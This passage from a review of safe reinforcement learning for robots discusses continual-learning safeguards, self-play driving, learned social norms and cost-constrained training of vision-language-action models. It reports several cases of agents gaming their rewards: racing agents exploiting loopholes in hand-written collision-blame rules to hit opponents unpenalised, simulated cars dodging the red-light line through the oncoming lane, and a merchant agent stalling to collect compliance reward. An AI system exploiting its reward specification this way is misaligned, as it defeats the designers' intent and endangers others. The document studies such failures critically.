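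CF-EWC was a more direct attempt to protect safe behaviour. It changes how the program measures each weight's importance, without changing the reward. It divides each sample's contribution by 1 + c, where c is the sample's cost. Weights tied to high-cost behaviour get less protection, so later training can change them more freely. A sample with the mug on its side counts for 1/91 of its normal value, but a sample of a runner speeding still counts for half.

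CF-EWC broke the limits about as often as PPO with EWC, probably because nothing in its training discouraged unsafe actions. A policy trained only for speed has little safe behaviour to preserve, and the later training that changes its weights also rewards speed. Coursey and colleagues conclude that allowing a network to forget unsafe behaviour isn't enough to make it safe.

They also tried adding the cost penalty to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, and the cheetah's cost returned to 6,423. They suggest that the penalty was too weak relative to the other terms, but every reported figure matches the result for PPO with EWC to the last decimal place, so the penalty may have had no effect. This would happen if the program added the recorded cost as a plain number, because a number that does not depend on the weights gives the learning algorithm no information about how to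 change them.

### Continued training on a real arm

Researchers have also tested EWC on a physical robot. In *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to move a KUKA arm to four targets using two of its joints. An episode ended with a cost if either joint reached its rotation limit. In simulation, they varied the joints' stiffness and damping widely and added 20 per cent noise to the observations. They then continued training on the real arm or a realistic simulation of it, with one target at a time and 100 episodes per target.

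During this second stage, EWC kept the policy's weights close to those learned in the varied simulation. The cost limit was a tenth of the earlier one, to discourage risky exploration. The algorithm also switched objectives depending on the current cost. It optimised only for lower cost when the cost was well above the limit, and only for higher reward when the cost was well below it. Near the limit, it optimised for both, and if the two objectives required opposing changes to the weights, it removed the conflicting part of each change.

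Josifovski and colleagues report that the policy adapted to current conditions without forgetting the general policy, while keeping safety risks low. This is encouraging, but the test was easier than the change from a tap to a button, because the four targets were versions of one task and the safety limit concerned joint angles that the robot could measure directly.

### Keeping the weights inside a safe region

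EWC discourages changes to important weights but does not forbid them. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) instead calculates a range for every weight such that any policy within those ranges still acts safely on the old task. If an update pushes a weight outside its range, the program moves it back to the nearest permitted value. For example, if a weight starts at 0.80 and may move by at most 0.05, an update to 0.90 becomes 0.85.

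To find the ranges, the program needs a list of every state where some action could lead directly to harm, and of the safe actions in each. One test environment was Frozen Lake, a small grid where an agent must reach a goal without stepping into holes. If a cell beside a hole has two safe directions and the policy gives them more than two-thirds of the total probability, at least one of them has a probability above one-third. The unsafe directions together have less than one-third, so the most probable direction must be safe.

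The program checks such a condition for ranges of weights at once. It passes the ranges through the network and estimates the lowest probability that the network could assign to the safe directions. This estimate is cautious and becomes less precise in deeper networks, so the permitted ranges can be narrower than safety requires.

Anisimov and colleagues trained agents on one Frozen Lake layout, then on another with the holes in different places. They repeated this ten times and tested each agent on both layouts.

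| Method of further training | Safe choices beside holes, old layout | Runs without a fall, old layout | Success on new layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| EWC | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without protection, the agent chose wrongly in only about one in eight dangerous cells, yet it fell in 90 per cent of runs. A single wrong choice can make the agent fall in most runs if that cell lies on its usual route.

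The agent's input also included a label for the current layout, so the network could in principle have learned a different route for each. Unprotected training on the second layout still damaged its behaviour on the first. Labelling two tasks evidently doesn't stop training on one from overwriting what the network learned for the other when they share weights.

In a second grid, agents had to collect good apples and avoid poisoned ones. After unprotected training or EWC, the agents' policies were unsafe in some states of the old layout, but the agents did not reach those states in their test runs. SafeAdapt left no unsafe choices on the old layout and did as well on the new one as unprotected training. On larger Frozen Lake grids of up to 8 by 8 cells, SafeAdapt stayed perfectly safe on the old layout but performed modestly worse on the new one at the largest size.

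The guarantee requires a finite list of states and actions, knowledge of which actions are unsafe, a policy that is already safe, and an agent that always takes its most probable action. Engineers cannot list every state of a walking robot, because its joint angles and speeds vary continuously. The guarantee also covers only the old task, so a policy that stays within its permitted ranges could still be unsafe on the new one. Those ranges may also contain no policy that performs the new task well.

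Anisimov and colleagues note that a runtime filter can hide this kind of forgetting, because it blocks unsafe actions even when the policy has started to propose them again. Engineers who leave a filter on during further training would need to watch how often it intervenes.

### A separate network for hazards

An older approach keeps safety out of the weights that learn the task. Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, gave a simulated robot an ordinary policy network and a second network, which they called an instinct. The robot's action was a mixture of their outputs:

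action = m × policy's action + (1 − m) × instinct's action

The instinct network set m, the weight given to the policy's action, between 0 and 1. The instinct network's own action got the remaining weight, so near a hazard it could lower m and steer the robot away. For example, if the policy output a forward movement of 0.1, and the instinct network output an m of 0.2 and an action of −0.05, the robot would back away at 0.02.

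Grbic and Risi trained a policy to reach a goal with no hazards present, then froze it, added hazards, and trained an instinct network to keep the robot away from them. The instinct network received more reward when it left the policy in control and the robot approached its goal, which discouraged it from simply stopping the robot. It received a large penalty when the robot entered a hazard. Finally, they froze the instinct network and paired it with an untrained policy, which had to learn to press buttons or push a box.

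On the button task, the robot with the instinct spent a median of 608 steps in hazards over about 65 million steps of training. A new policy without an instinct spent far more, as did a single network that had already trained among hazards on the goal task. Pre-training helped on both tasks, but the pre-trained network still entered hazards often at the start of training on the box task. The robot with the instinct performed similarly to the others on the box task and slightly worse on the button task, where it moved more carefully.

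Grbic and Risi attribute the pre-trained network's early collisions on the box task to random exploration, so the comparison does not show that the network forgot the hazards. The instinct network protected the robot from both random exploration and forgetting, because it corrected random actions and further training could not change it.

Freezing the network also meant that it could not learn about new hazards. In these tests, the robot detected every hazard with dedicated sensors whose readings meant the same thing in all tasks. But an instinct network that had learned to recognise grey cylinders would still not respond to red boxes, however long the policy trained.

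Whether such a robot has internalised its limit depends on whether we count the instinct network as part of the policy. The network is a learned part of the controller, but it also works much like a safety filter. Grbic and Risi did not report what happened when they removed it. The policy beside it had few collisions to learn from, so it may have learned as little about hazards as the filter-only policy in CBF-RL.

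### Checking a robot after each update

A robot that stayed within a safety limit before an update needs to be tested again afterwards. Zhou and colleagues recommend measuring safety costs in both old and current conditions, and including the robot's trials while it was adapting. They also recommend testing immediately after each update, because an average for the finished policy can hide early failures like CPO's when the task changed. To separate the effect of an update from that of a changed environment, they suggest comparing the updated robot with a copy that has stopped learning.

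Small risks can also add up over repeated updates. If the chance of a violation in round k is at most δₖ, the chance of at least one violation in K rounds is at most

δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_K

A robot whose risk is limited to 0.1 per cent in each round of learning could have a total risk of up to 10 per cent after 100 rounds. This total is valid only if each round's limit is correct for the robot's current state, because worn joints or changed weights can make an earlier estimate wrong. It must also include the risk from updates that engineers test and reject, since the robot can cause damage during those tests.

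## Can robots learn norms of conduct towards others?

Giving way, keeping a polite distance and not forcing others to brake depend on what others do as well as on the robot's own actions, unlike most of the limits described so far, such as a top speed or a maximum torque. Engineers can penalise bad conduct directly, let agents learn by sharing a road, let other agents punish breaches, or write the rules in formal logic. Nearly all the evidence on these methods comes from simulated cars and game characters.

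### A road full of copies

In self-play, an agent learns by interacting with copies of itself, as programs for chess and Go have done. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to driving. Its simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, from pedestrians to lorries. One neural network controls them all. A full training run covers 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days and uses no human driving data.

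Each road user earns reward for reaching its waypoints, moving forward and keeping to its lane. It loses reward for collisions (more at high speed), leaving the road, reversing, accelerating harshly and crossing the line at a red light. The reward has no term for giving way or letting another car merge. The trained cars nevertheless alternated at merges, turned across oncoming traffic and filed past an accident that blocked all lanes but one. Cars in the far lane still failed to merge reliably at the accident after 10 billion steps of training, but they all got through after 100 billion.

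The simulator sets the weights of these reward terms at random for each agent. The network receives the weights of the agent it is controlling, much as ANYmal's policy received a risk setting, so one network can drive in many styles. Drivers range from aggressive to cautious as the collision weight increases. Reducing the red-light weight makes a car more likely to run a red light, and a few cars drive against the traffic.

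No agent can see another's reward weights, so each has to be ready for both careful and careless neighbours. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also had up to 5 per cent of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10 per cent brake hard at random moments. The researchers wanted a defensive driver that does not need others to cooperate.

In a long simulated test, the agents averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite one police-reported crash per 829,000 km for human drivers in the United States, and as many as one per 24,800 km in San Francisco. But they ran the long test with every agent set to prioritise safety, and with less noise and more frequent control than in training. The result therefore applies to traffic in which every car is driven by a copy of the same careful agent, and is little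 evidence of how safely one such car would drive among humans.

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained similar agents on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and recorded which of them crashed. In 49 per cent of collisions, at least one driver was careless, with a collision weight in the lowest tenth of the range. Only 19 per cent of randomly chosen pairs would include such a driver. The other vehicle's weight made little difference, so a careful driver had limited ability to avoid a careless one.

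### What the reward left out

Much of the good conduct of Gigaflow's agents was built into the reward. Engineers included penalties for collisions and running red lights, and arranged the training to produce patience. An agent loses a small amount of reward at each step unless it is stationary, so it loses less by waiting at a junction.

Red lights in training also last no more than 10 seconds, because the discount factor makes an agent value later rewards less. Suppose, for illustration, that the rewards beyond a red light are worth 10, the discount factor is 0.99 and each step lasts 0.3 seconds. Waiting 10 seconds reduces the value of those rewards by about 2.8, and waiting a minute reduces it by about 8.7. A penalty of 5 for crossing would be enough to make the agent wait at the short light but not at the long one. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that their agents also waited at much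 longer lights in tests, although training with such lights might have taught them to cross on red. They attribute the waiting to the policy reacting only to the present scene and not to how long the agent has waited.

Sisask and colleagues tested which road rules their agents had learned without a specific reward for following them. The agents had learned to turn from the correct lane. In 128 scenarios where the car started in the wrong lane, it changed lanes before the turn in all but one.

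At junctions, by contrast, the agents could see the lines where a car on a side road must give way, but they received no penalty for ignoring them. The researchers set up 63 scenarios in which two cars, one on a main road and one on a side road, would collide if neither changed speed. No cars collided, but in 59 per cent of cases the car on the main road gave way, the reverse of the rule. Hiding the lines changed the outcome in only one scenario.

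The agents had evidently learned to settle who goes first, but not by the rule human drivers use. Their method works when the same policy drives both cars, but a human on the main road would expect the other car to wait and might not slow down.

Conduct towards pedestrians was inconsistent too. The car stopped in 39 per cent of scenarios where a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing. When a pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14 per cent, drove behind the pedestrian in 71 per cent and drove in front in 15 per cent. Sisask and colleagues count passing behind as yielding, which gives a yielding rate of 85 per cent. A pedestrian might not count a car that passes close behind as yielding, and the rate would be much lower if cars were required to stop.

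The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction, and the car sometimes avoided the penalty for running the light by going round the line through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers reviewed in another simulator, CARLA. Most of the rest occurred because CARLA, unlike the first simulator, also penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light changes.

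These agents had a network about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's, and the version in the junction tests trained on only 57 years of driving. More training might improve their conduct, but it would not obviously teach them which road has priority, since any consistent way of deciding who goes first would earn about the same reward. Gigaflow committed almost no stop-sign violations in CARLA. However, one part of its paper mentions a penalty for running stop signs and another lists only a red-light penalty, so it is unclear whether Gigaflow learned to stop without being penalised.

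### Sportsmanship as a set of penalties

An earlier project shows how hard it can be to write the penalty. In 2021, Sony's GT Sophy raced leading human players in the video game Gran Turismo. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) explains that racing accepts some contact between cars and that human stewards judge in context who deserves a penalty. The agent received only a signal from the game that two cars had touched.

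Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) reports that engineers began by penalising a racing agent for every collision. The agent then braked too readily near opponents and gave way when they approached. With very large penalties, it pulled off to the side, waited for the other cars to pass and drove round alone, which avoided collisions but left it no chance of winning.

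They next tried to penalise only the collisions that the agents caused. They had too few labelled examples to train a program to assign blame, so they wrote rules by hand, but each version left a loophole that let the agents hit opponents without a penalty. About a week before the first public race, the agents were pushing cars out of the way and blocking aggressively, and testers warned that stewards would disqualify them.

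The final reward included a small penalty for any contact and larger penalties for clear offences. The penalty for hitting a car from behind grew with the square of the difference in speed, so a collision at a difference of 20 km/h carried four times the penalty of one at 10 km/h. On the fastest track, a further penalty covered incidents such as sideswipes on a straight and collisions in the middle of a turn.

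GT Sophy's team lost the July race to the humans by 86 points to 70. It had two collision infractions and a warning, and the humans had one infraction. It won the October rematch by 104 to 52. In the last race of that event, it received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. By the stewards' standard, its conduct was roughly comparable to its opponents'.

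A penalty for any contact made the early agents timid but not the final one. Sony AI attributes the difference to better driving near other cars and better opponents in training. An agent that cannot pass safely can avoid the penalty by staying away from other cars, so timidity can reflect a lack of skill as well as the size of the penalty.

### Punishment by other agents

In a human community, other people do much of the work of enforcing norms. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) studies simulated agents that forage for berries and can punish one another. One kind of berry is poisonous, but an agent that eats it has done many other things by the time the harm comes, so it struggles to connect the two.

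A taboo helps because punishment for eating the poisonous berry can come much sooner than the illness. Köster and colleagues found that agents learned to avoid the berry better when others punished them for eating it. Adding a second taboo, against a harmless berry, further improved the group's overall returns. They call the second taboo a "silly rule" and argue that it helps agents learn to enforce and obey rules in general. The 2020 version, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, reports that the better outcomes came in the middle stages of learning.

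An agent trained this way learns what the group punishes, so it may avoid both the poisonous berry and the harmless one, and its behaviour would not show which is dangerous. If it later joined a group that punished neither, it would go on avoiding both as long as its weights were fixed. If it kept learning, it would probably stop avoiding the harmless berry, which would now provide food without a penalty. The poison would still discourage it from eating the other berry, but only through the delayed harm that was hard to learn from in the first place.

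Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built an agent that learns a group's rules by observing every punishment in the group. One part of the agent sorts behaviour into approved and disapproved. Social norms emerged in groups containing such agents. These agents come closer than a solitary walking robot to what Westra and Andrews call ought-thought, because they follow and enforce the norms of a community, although the designers built in their motivation to punish as the group does.

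### Rules written in logic

A designer who already knows the rule can state it directly. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which an authority writes rules in a logic that can express "always", "next" and "until". A program tracks whether the agent's history satisfies each rule and adds reward when it does.

Rewarding obedience can backfire, as Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, show with a simulated merchant. The merchant earns 50 points for gathering ore or wood and 100 for each item it delivers to market. A rule forbids taking wood, and the merchant receives a reward r at every step on which it does not break the rule. The discount factor is 0.9. Taking wood earns 50 points at once and 100 six steps later, which is worth

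50 + 100 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 103.1

The merchant therefore leaves the wood alone only if r is above 103.1. But it also collects r each time it fails to escape the bandit-filled area where it starts, and it can fail 15 times before it loses 50 points. The journey to market takes only ten steps, so r has to be below 60.0 for the journey to be worth more than stalling. No value of r meets both conditions.

Neufeld and colleagues instead penalise each breach. In this example, a penalty above 103.1 is enough to protect the trees, and the robot no longer gains anything by stalling. Their version also allows exceptions and duties that arise from a breach. For instance, a robot might have a duty not to block a doorway, and a further duty to move at once if it does.

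Rules can also conflict. Suppose a delivery robot has to stay a metre away from people and keep to the right of a corridor, and someone is standing on the right. The penalty is 10 for passing too close and 1 for each step on the left. If passing on the left takes 5 steps, the robot crosses over and loses 5. If a row of trolleys would keep it on the left for 20 steps, it passes too close to the person and loses 10. A designer who wants keeping a distance always to take priority needs a larger penalty for passing too close. In a run of 200 steps without discounting, a penalty above 200 is enough, because the robot can lose at most 200 by staying on the left.

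Multi-objective reinforcement learning avoids this calculation by keeping a separate total for each objective. The designer can then rank the objectives, so that training first minimises close passes, then steps on the left, and only then improves delivery times. The drawback appears when outcomes are uncertain. Under a strict ranking, cutting the chance of a close pass by 0.1 percentage points justifies any number of extra steps on the left, whereas with a penalty of 201 it justifies only about 0.2. The robot that ranks highest may therefore be one that never enters the corridor.

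A precisely stated rule may not capture what the designer meant. For example, the cars that drove round the red-light line satisfied a precise condition. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis on teaching norms to reinforcement learning agents, treats "norm avoidance" as a separate problem and offers a preliminary definition and a partial solution.

### Among strangers

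An agent can avoid penalties among the agents it trained with and still behave badly towards others. Wurman and colleagues found that racing only against copies of itself prepared GT Sophy poorly to race people. A human might brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than a copy would, and an agent that did not expect this would hit the car from behind and be penalised.

Researchers trained five agents with each of three groups of opponents, then raced them all against the October version of GT Sophy. Agents that had met only the game's built-in drivers caused many collisions. Agents that had trained among aggressive drivers learned to avoid other cars and were not competitive. Those that had trained with a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved agents did best at both avoiding collisions and competing. However, GT Sophy had trained with the same mixture, so it was a more familiar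 opponent for these agents than for the others.

More practice with the same partners doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained driving agents by self-play for up to 100 billion steps, then tested them among self-play drivers and among cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the distance to the car ahead. Longer training did not close the gap in the agents' performance between the two kinds of traffic. The paper recommends randomising the reward weights, as Gigaflow does, to make the training partners more varied.

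Gigaflow's results among unfamiliar drivers support this. In a test based on recorded traffic, where the same kind of formula controlled the other cars, its agent collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed the collisions themselves and judged only five to be both avoidable and their agent's fault. Sisask and colleagues also randomised the weights, but their better model collided in 2.2 per cent of scenarios, about five times as often as Gigaflow's. They conclude that their policies relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation. For example, their car sometimes pulled out to overtake when another vehicle was approaching. Both braked, and neither then moved out of the way.

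None of these driving tests included people who could react to the car. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that drivers trained by self-play may behave differently from humans and fail to coordinate safely with them. One response is to add examples of human driving to self-play, as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) did in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. Sisask and colleagues suggest using such examples for rules, such as yielding at a stop line, for which they have found no general way to calculate whether a car obeyed.

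Some rules should vary from place to place. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's view that people follow a social norm on condition that others who matter to them follow or approve of it, whereas moral norms are often considered unconditional. A robot should avoid hitting people no matter who is around, but it should drive on whichever side the local drivers use. Gigaflow's agent handled both left-hand and right-hand traffic, with a map that showed the direction of each lane. A map does not show whether local drivers usually let others merge, so a robot would have to learn that from the drivers around it.

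## Does reinforcement learning make vision-language-action robots safer?

Most of the robots and simulated agents described so far had no useful behaviour when reinforcement learning began, but a vision-language-action model (VLA) usually already has considerable skill. A VLA is a large neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs robot actions. If it steers an arm round a glass, it may have learned to do so before reinforcement learning.

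### How engineers build a VLA

Engineers usually build a vision-language-action model by extending a vision-language model, trained on large collections of images and text, to output actions, as Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Your Model Already Knows*. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, combines a language model based on Llama 2 with two pre-trained image networks, according to Tayal and Nambi's *ShieldVLA* (2026).

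The network then learns to imitate demonstrations. Training adjusts its weights until its output for the images and instruction from a recorded run matches the recorded action. In a common format, an action is seven numbers: six for the change in the gripper's position and orientation, and one for opening or closing it. Some VLAs are then trained further with reinforcement learning.

Any of these stages could produce caution. A robot might learn to associate knives with injury from text and pictures, and to avoid a glass from recordings of people steering the arm round it. Reinforcement learning can add a penalty for hitting the glass. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, experimenters have to train several copies of the same imitation-trained network, changing only the rewards and penalties.

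### What a reward for success leaves out

A typical task reward is 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. Several VLA training programs use an algorithm called GRPO, which runs the same task several times and scores each run against the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a robot tries four times to put a bottle on a shelf. Three attempts succeed, but in one of them the robot also knocks over a glass. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so each success has an advantage of 0.58 and the failure has −1.73. Training makes the success with the knocked-over glass more likely by the same amount as the other two.

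Rewarding success can still teach a robot to avoid some collisions, because collisions sometimes ruin the task. *SafeDojo* (2026) points out that a collision can block the arm, loosen its grip or push the target away. The reward therefore discourages only the collisions that cause failure.

In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran existing VLAs on two standard sets of simulated tasks, LIBERO for tabletops and RoboCasa-365 for kitchens. They checked each run for eight kinds of unsafe behaviour, including contact forces above 200 newtons, moving a bystander object by more than 5 millimetres, tilting a carried object by more than 15 degrees, and the arm hitting itself. The benchmark applies only the limits that make sense for a task, so the tilt limit does not apply when the robot has to lay a bottle in a wine rack. A run counts as safe if it meets every limit that applies.

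They also score how bad a breach is:

severity = min(1, excess over the limit / (severe level − limit))

The severe level for contact force is 400 newtons. A force of 201 newtons scores 0.005, 300 scores 0.5, and 400 or more scores 1. Each run gets the score of its worst breach.

Fan and colleagues tested 24 VLAs: 18 on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa-365, including three tested on both. On LIBERO, 15 policies completed more than 90 per cent of their tasks, yet 18 to 28 per cent of their runs were unsafe. On RoboCasa-365, each policy broke a limit in 38 to 56 per cent of its successful runs. The most successful policy on RoboCasa-365, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, completed 81.9 per cent of its tasks but ranked sixth of nine for safety.

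Failed runs were more dangerous than successful ones. Across both sets of tasks, 58 per cent of failed runs broke a limit, compared with 22 per cent of successful runs. This fits the idea that some collisions prevent the robot from earning its reward, although a robot may also bump into things because it is already failing.

The two LIBERO policies that had undergone reinforcement learning were safe in 76.4 and 78.2 per cent of runs. The 13 imitation-trained policies that also completed more than 90 per cent of their tasks averaged 79.2 per cent. Reinforcement learning for task success brought no visible gain in safety, but the policies also differed in design and training data, so this comparison cannot isolate its effect.

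The absolute figures depend heavily on the limits. When Fan and colleagues raised the force limit to 500 newtons, the average share of safe runs rose from 78.1 to 87.0 per cent on LIBERO and from 49.1 to 76.8 per cent on RoboCasa-365. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run of every policy broke a limit, so the problem may lie in the task or the limit. The simulator's contact forces are also approximate. In a small trial on a real SO-101 arm, which used video to check two kinds of limit, 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe.

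Safety labels can provide information about safety that the task reward lacks. Fan and colleagues collected 1,600 runs from a VLA called π0.5 and formed 607 pairs of successful runs. Each pair had one safe and one unsafe run from the same starting position. They trained the model to prefer the safe run in each pair, a method called direct preference optimisation. Averaged over three training runs, safe behaviour rose from 85.0 to 90.8 per cent, while task success fell from 99.5 to 98.7 per cent. The model learned from a fixed set of pairs rather than by trial and error, so a VLA can become safer without reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

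### A cost budget for household robots

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning with an explicit safety cost in *SafeVLA*. They started with SPOC, a VLA that had learned from simulated demonstrations to control a mobile robot with an arm. The robot had to find an object in a home, pick up an object in front of it, or fetch an object by doing both.

The training problem was a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) with a Lagrange multiplier and a reward that depended on the written instruction. The cost budget was a fifth of the cost reached by a policy trained only for task success. On the finding task, that policy's cost was about 11.6, so the budget was about 2.3.

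Zhang and colleagues filled the simulated homes with situations likely to provoke mistakes, so that training could penalise them. They drew on 150,000 generated interiors and a library of 800,000 objects. Each of these mistakes added 1 to the cost:

- getting stuck in a tight corner or hitting its walls repeatedly
- hitting something that the robot had seen earlier but that was now out of view
- damaging fragile items close to the target
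- making a badly placed object fall, such as a knife on the edge of a table
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove.

The table gives task success and average cost per run on test tasks that the researchers had kept out of training.

| Training | Find | Pick up | Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 43.0% / 13.5 | 86.0% / 10.3 | 14.0% / 14.0 |
| Reward for task success | 82.2% / 12.4 | 91.2% / 7.1 | 60.5% / 43.4 |
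| Task reward minus a fixed penalty | 75.0% / 4.8 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 45.0% / 18.2 |
| SafeVLA's cost budget | 86.5% / 1.9 | 92.8% / 0.4 | 63.7% / 8.1 |

Compared with rewarding success alone, the cost budget reduced the average cost over the three tasks by 84 per cent and raised the success rate by about 3 percentage points. On the fetching task, rewarding success alone made the robot far more capable but tripled its cost. The higher cost may not mean that each movement became riskier, because a robot that reaches more objects has more chances to break something.

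Tasks the robot could not complete give a stronger sign that rewarding only success can encourage recklessness. Zhang and colleagues gave the policies unfamiliar goals and instructions, so nearly every run failed. The average cost was 14.6 for the imitation-trained policy, 71.7 for the one rewarded only for success and 2.2 for SafeVLA. The robot rewarded only for success repeatedly collided with things while making no progress. SafeVLA's robot usually explored for a while and then largely stopped, which is sensible when a task is impossible but is also an easy way to keep the cost low.

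The homes used in training made a large difference. When Zhang and colleagues trained with the same constrained algorithm in simple one-room scenes without the hazards, the cost on the finding task was 5.0 instead of 1.9, and the success rate was 64.5 per cent instead of 86.5. The robot evidently learned less about safety from the simpler environment, but it is unclear how much of the difference came from the missing hazards and how much from having only one room.

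Zhang and colleagues then changed the colours, lighting and materials in the test homes. The average cost across these changes rose from 1.9 to 2.9 on the finding task and from 0.4 to 0.9 on the picking-up task. Despite these large relative increases, the robot was still much safer on both tasks than the success-trained policy had been in familiar conditions. On the fetching task, the cost rose by 2.2 from a starting value that the paper reports as both 8.08 and 8.98.

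The paper also argues that SafeVLA's safety is largely separate from its task performance, because safety cost and success were not significantly correlated. This conclusion depends on a strict 1 per cent significance threshold. The correlation was −0.18 (p = 0.014), which would be significant at the more usual 5 per cent level. For the success-trained policy, the correlation was −0.39, so the link was weaker in SafeVLA but had not disappeared.

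Zhang and colleagues ran a picking-up task on a physical two-armed robot. They report that it avoided obstacles much as it had in simulation, but they give no success rates. A separate pre-trained program converted the camera images into object positions for the policy, so the trial provides little evidence about whether the policy could recognise hazards in real images.

*VLSA* (2025) objects that this kind of training makes safety only a soft objective, and proposes a filter that needs no training instead.

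### One starting point, several rewards

*SafeDojo* comes closest to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on collision-free demonstrations, then trained the resulting network further with each of several reinforcement learning methods. Pre-training and imitation were therefore identical, so any later difference came from the extra training.

Their own method trains the policy inside a learned video model, so the robot can make mistakes without breaking anything. The video model takes an image of the scene and eight proposed actions, and generates the frames that should follow. One network scores those frames for task progress. A second network estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each of the eight steps, using the video model's internal representation of the current scene and the proposed actions. It learned from simulated runs, half of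 which contained collisions.

The cost of a run is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, so a brief danger isn't lost in a long safe run. Training then combines two advantages, one for reward and one for cost:

combined advantage = reward advantage − η × cost advantage

In the bottle example, suppose the successful run that knocks over the glass has a cost of 0.7 and the other three runs each have a cost of 0.1. The careless success then has a cost advantage of 1.73. With η at 0.2, its combined advantage falls from 0.58 to 0.23, while that of each careful success rises to 0.69. If η exceeds a third, training discourages the careless success. The program adjusts η as a Lagrange multiplier, with a limit of 0.2 on the average cost.

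The researchers tested the policies on SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with added obstacles, which comes from *VLSA*. At Level I, the obstacle is close to the target. At Level II, it is further away but in the arm's path, and no method was trained on that arrangement. A safe success is a task completed without a collision. The last two columns give the share of successes that were safe.

| Extra training after imitation | Safe success, Level I | Safe success, Level II | Share of successes that were safe, Level I | Share of successes that were safe, Level II |
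|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 43.4% | 75% | 83% |
| Task reward only (PPO) | 39.9% | 43.3% | 74% | 83% |
| Task reward only (WMPO, a video-model method) | 44.9% | 46.1% | 74% | 83% |
| Task reward only (WoVR, a video-model method) | 37.6% | 44.0% | 74% | 88% |
| Reward and cost (SafeVLA's method) | 45.0% | 49.5% | 83% | 88% |
| Reward and cost (SafeDojo) | 53.3% | 49.6% | 83% | 87% |

At Level I, rewarding only success barely changed the share of successes that were safe, compared with imitation alone. WMPO produced more safe successes than imitation, but only because it completed more tasks. Both methods with a cost raised the share to 83 per cent. The pattern is weaker at Level II, where WoVR did as well as the methods with a cost, though it completed fewer tasks.

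This is fairly good evidence that the safety cost, not reinforcement learning as such, made these robots more careful. It also limits how much we can attribute to the video model. SafeDojo completed more tasks than SafeVLA's method at Level I, but a similar share of its successes were safe, and the two methods performed almost equally on the unfamiliar arrangement.

The cost signal cannot distinguish a light touch from a hard blow, because the contact network was trained on labels that record only whether a collision happened. Errors in the generated video build up over a long task, and the method is sensitive to the starting value of η. On one task, safe success was 38 per cent when η started at 0.1, 58 per cent at 0.2 and 26 per cent at 0.6. Task success also collapsed at 0.6.

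*SafeDojo* also reports tests of the methods on a real Franka arm in five tasks. The SafeDojo method had the best averages, with 76 per cent task success and 70 per cent safe success, but the paper advises caution because there were few trials. The robot learned about collisions only from simulation, since its real-world demonstrations contained none.

### New colours and lighting

ShieldVLA, Tayal and Nambi's method, uses a safety cost to estimate whether the robot can still avoid danger from its current position, instead of subtracting a penalty everywhere. Training follows only the task reward when the robot can avoid danger, and only the safety estimate when it can't.

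The estimate Q comes from a safety margin, which is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it isn't:

Q = (1 − γ) × margin now + γ × min(margin now, best Q at the next step)

If the margin is 0.8 now but the best value at the next step is −0.2, then with γ at 0.99, Q is about −0.19. Training treats the present action as unsafe even though nothing has gone wrong yet. Using the minimum lowers the value of the earlier actions that led to a bad moment, whereas an ordinary sum of costs could hide that moment among many good ones.

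Tayal and Nambi obtained the margin by having a vision-language model rate camera images for features such as closeness to an obstacle and room to manoeuvre. They calibrated the ratings with one label per run, which recorded whether anything unsafe had happened. After training, the robot runs without the rating model, the safety estimate or a filter.

They then froze the weights and changed the simulator's appearance. In a task with a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, they recoloured the obstacles or surroundings purple, teal or dark green, none of which appeared in training, or made the lighting dim or warm. They left the shapes unchanged. They made similar changes to SafeVLA's finding and fetching tasks, and ran 200 episodes for each variant. They counted a run as a success only if the robot reached its goal without any safety violation, which helps explain why SafeVLA's success rates are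 lower here than in its own paper.

| Simulated task and method | As in training | New colours | New lighting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
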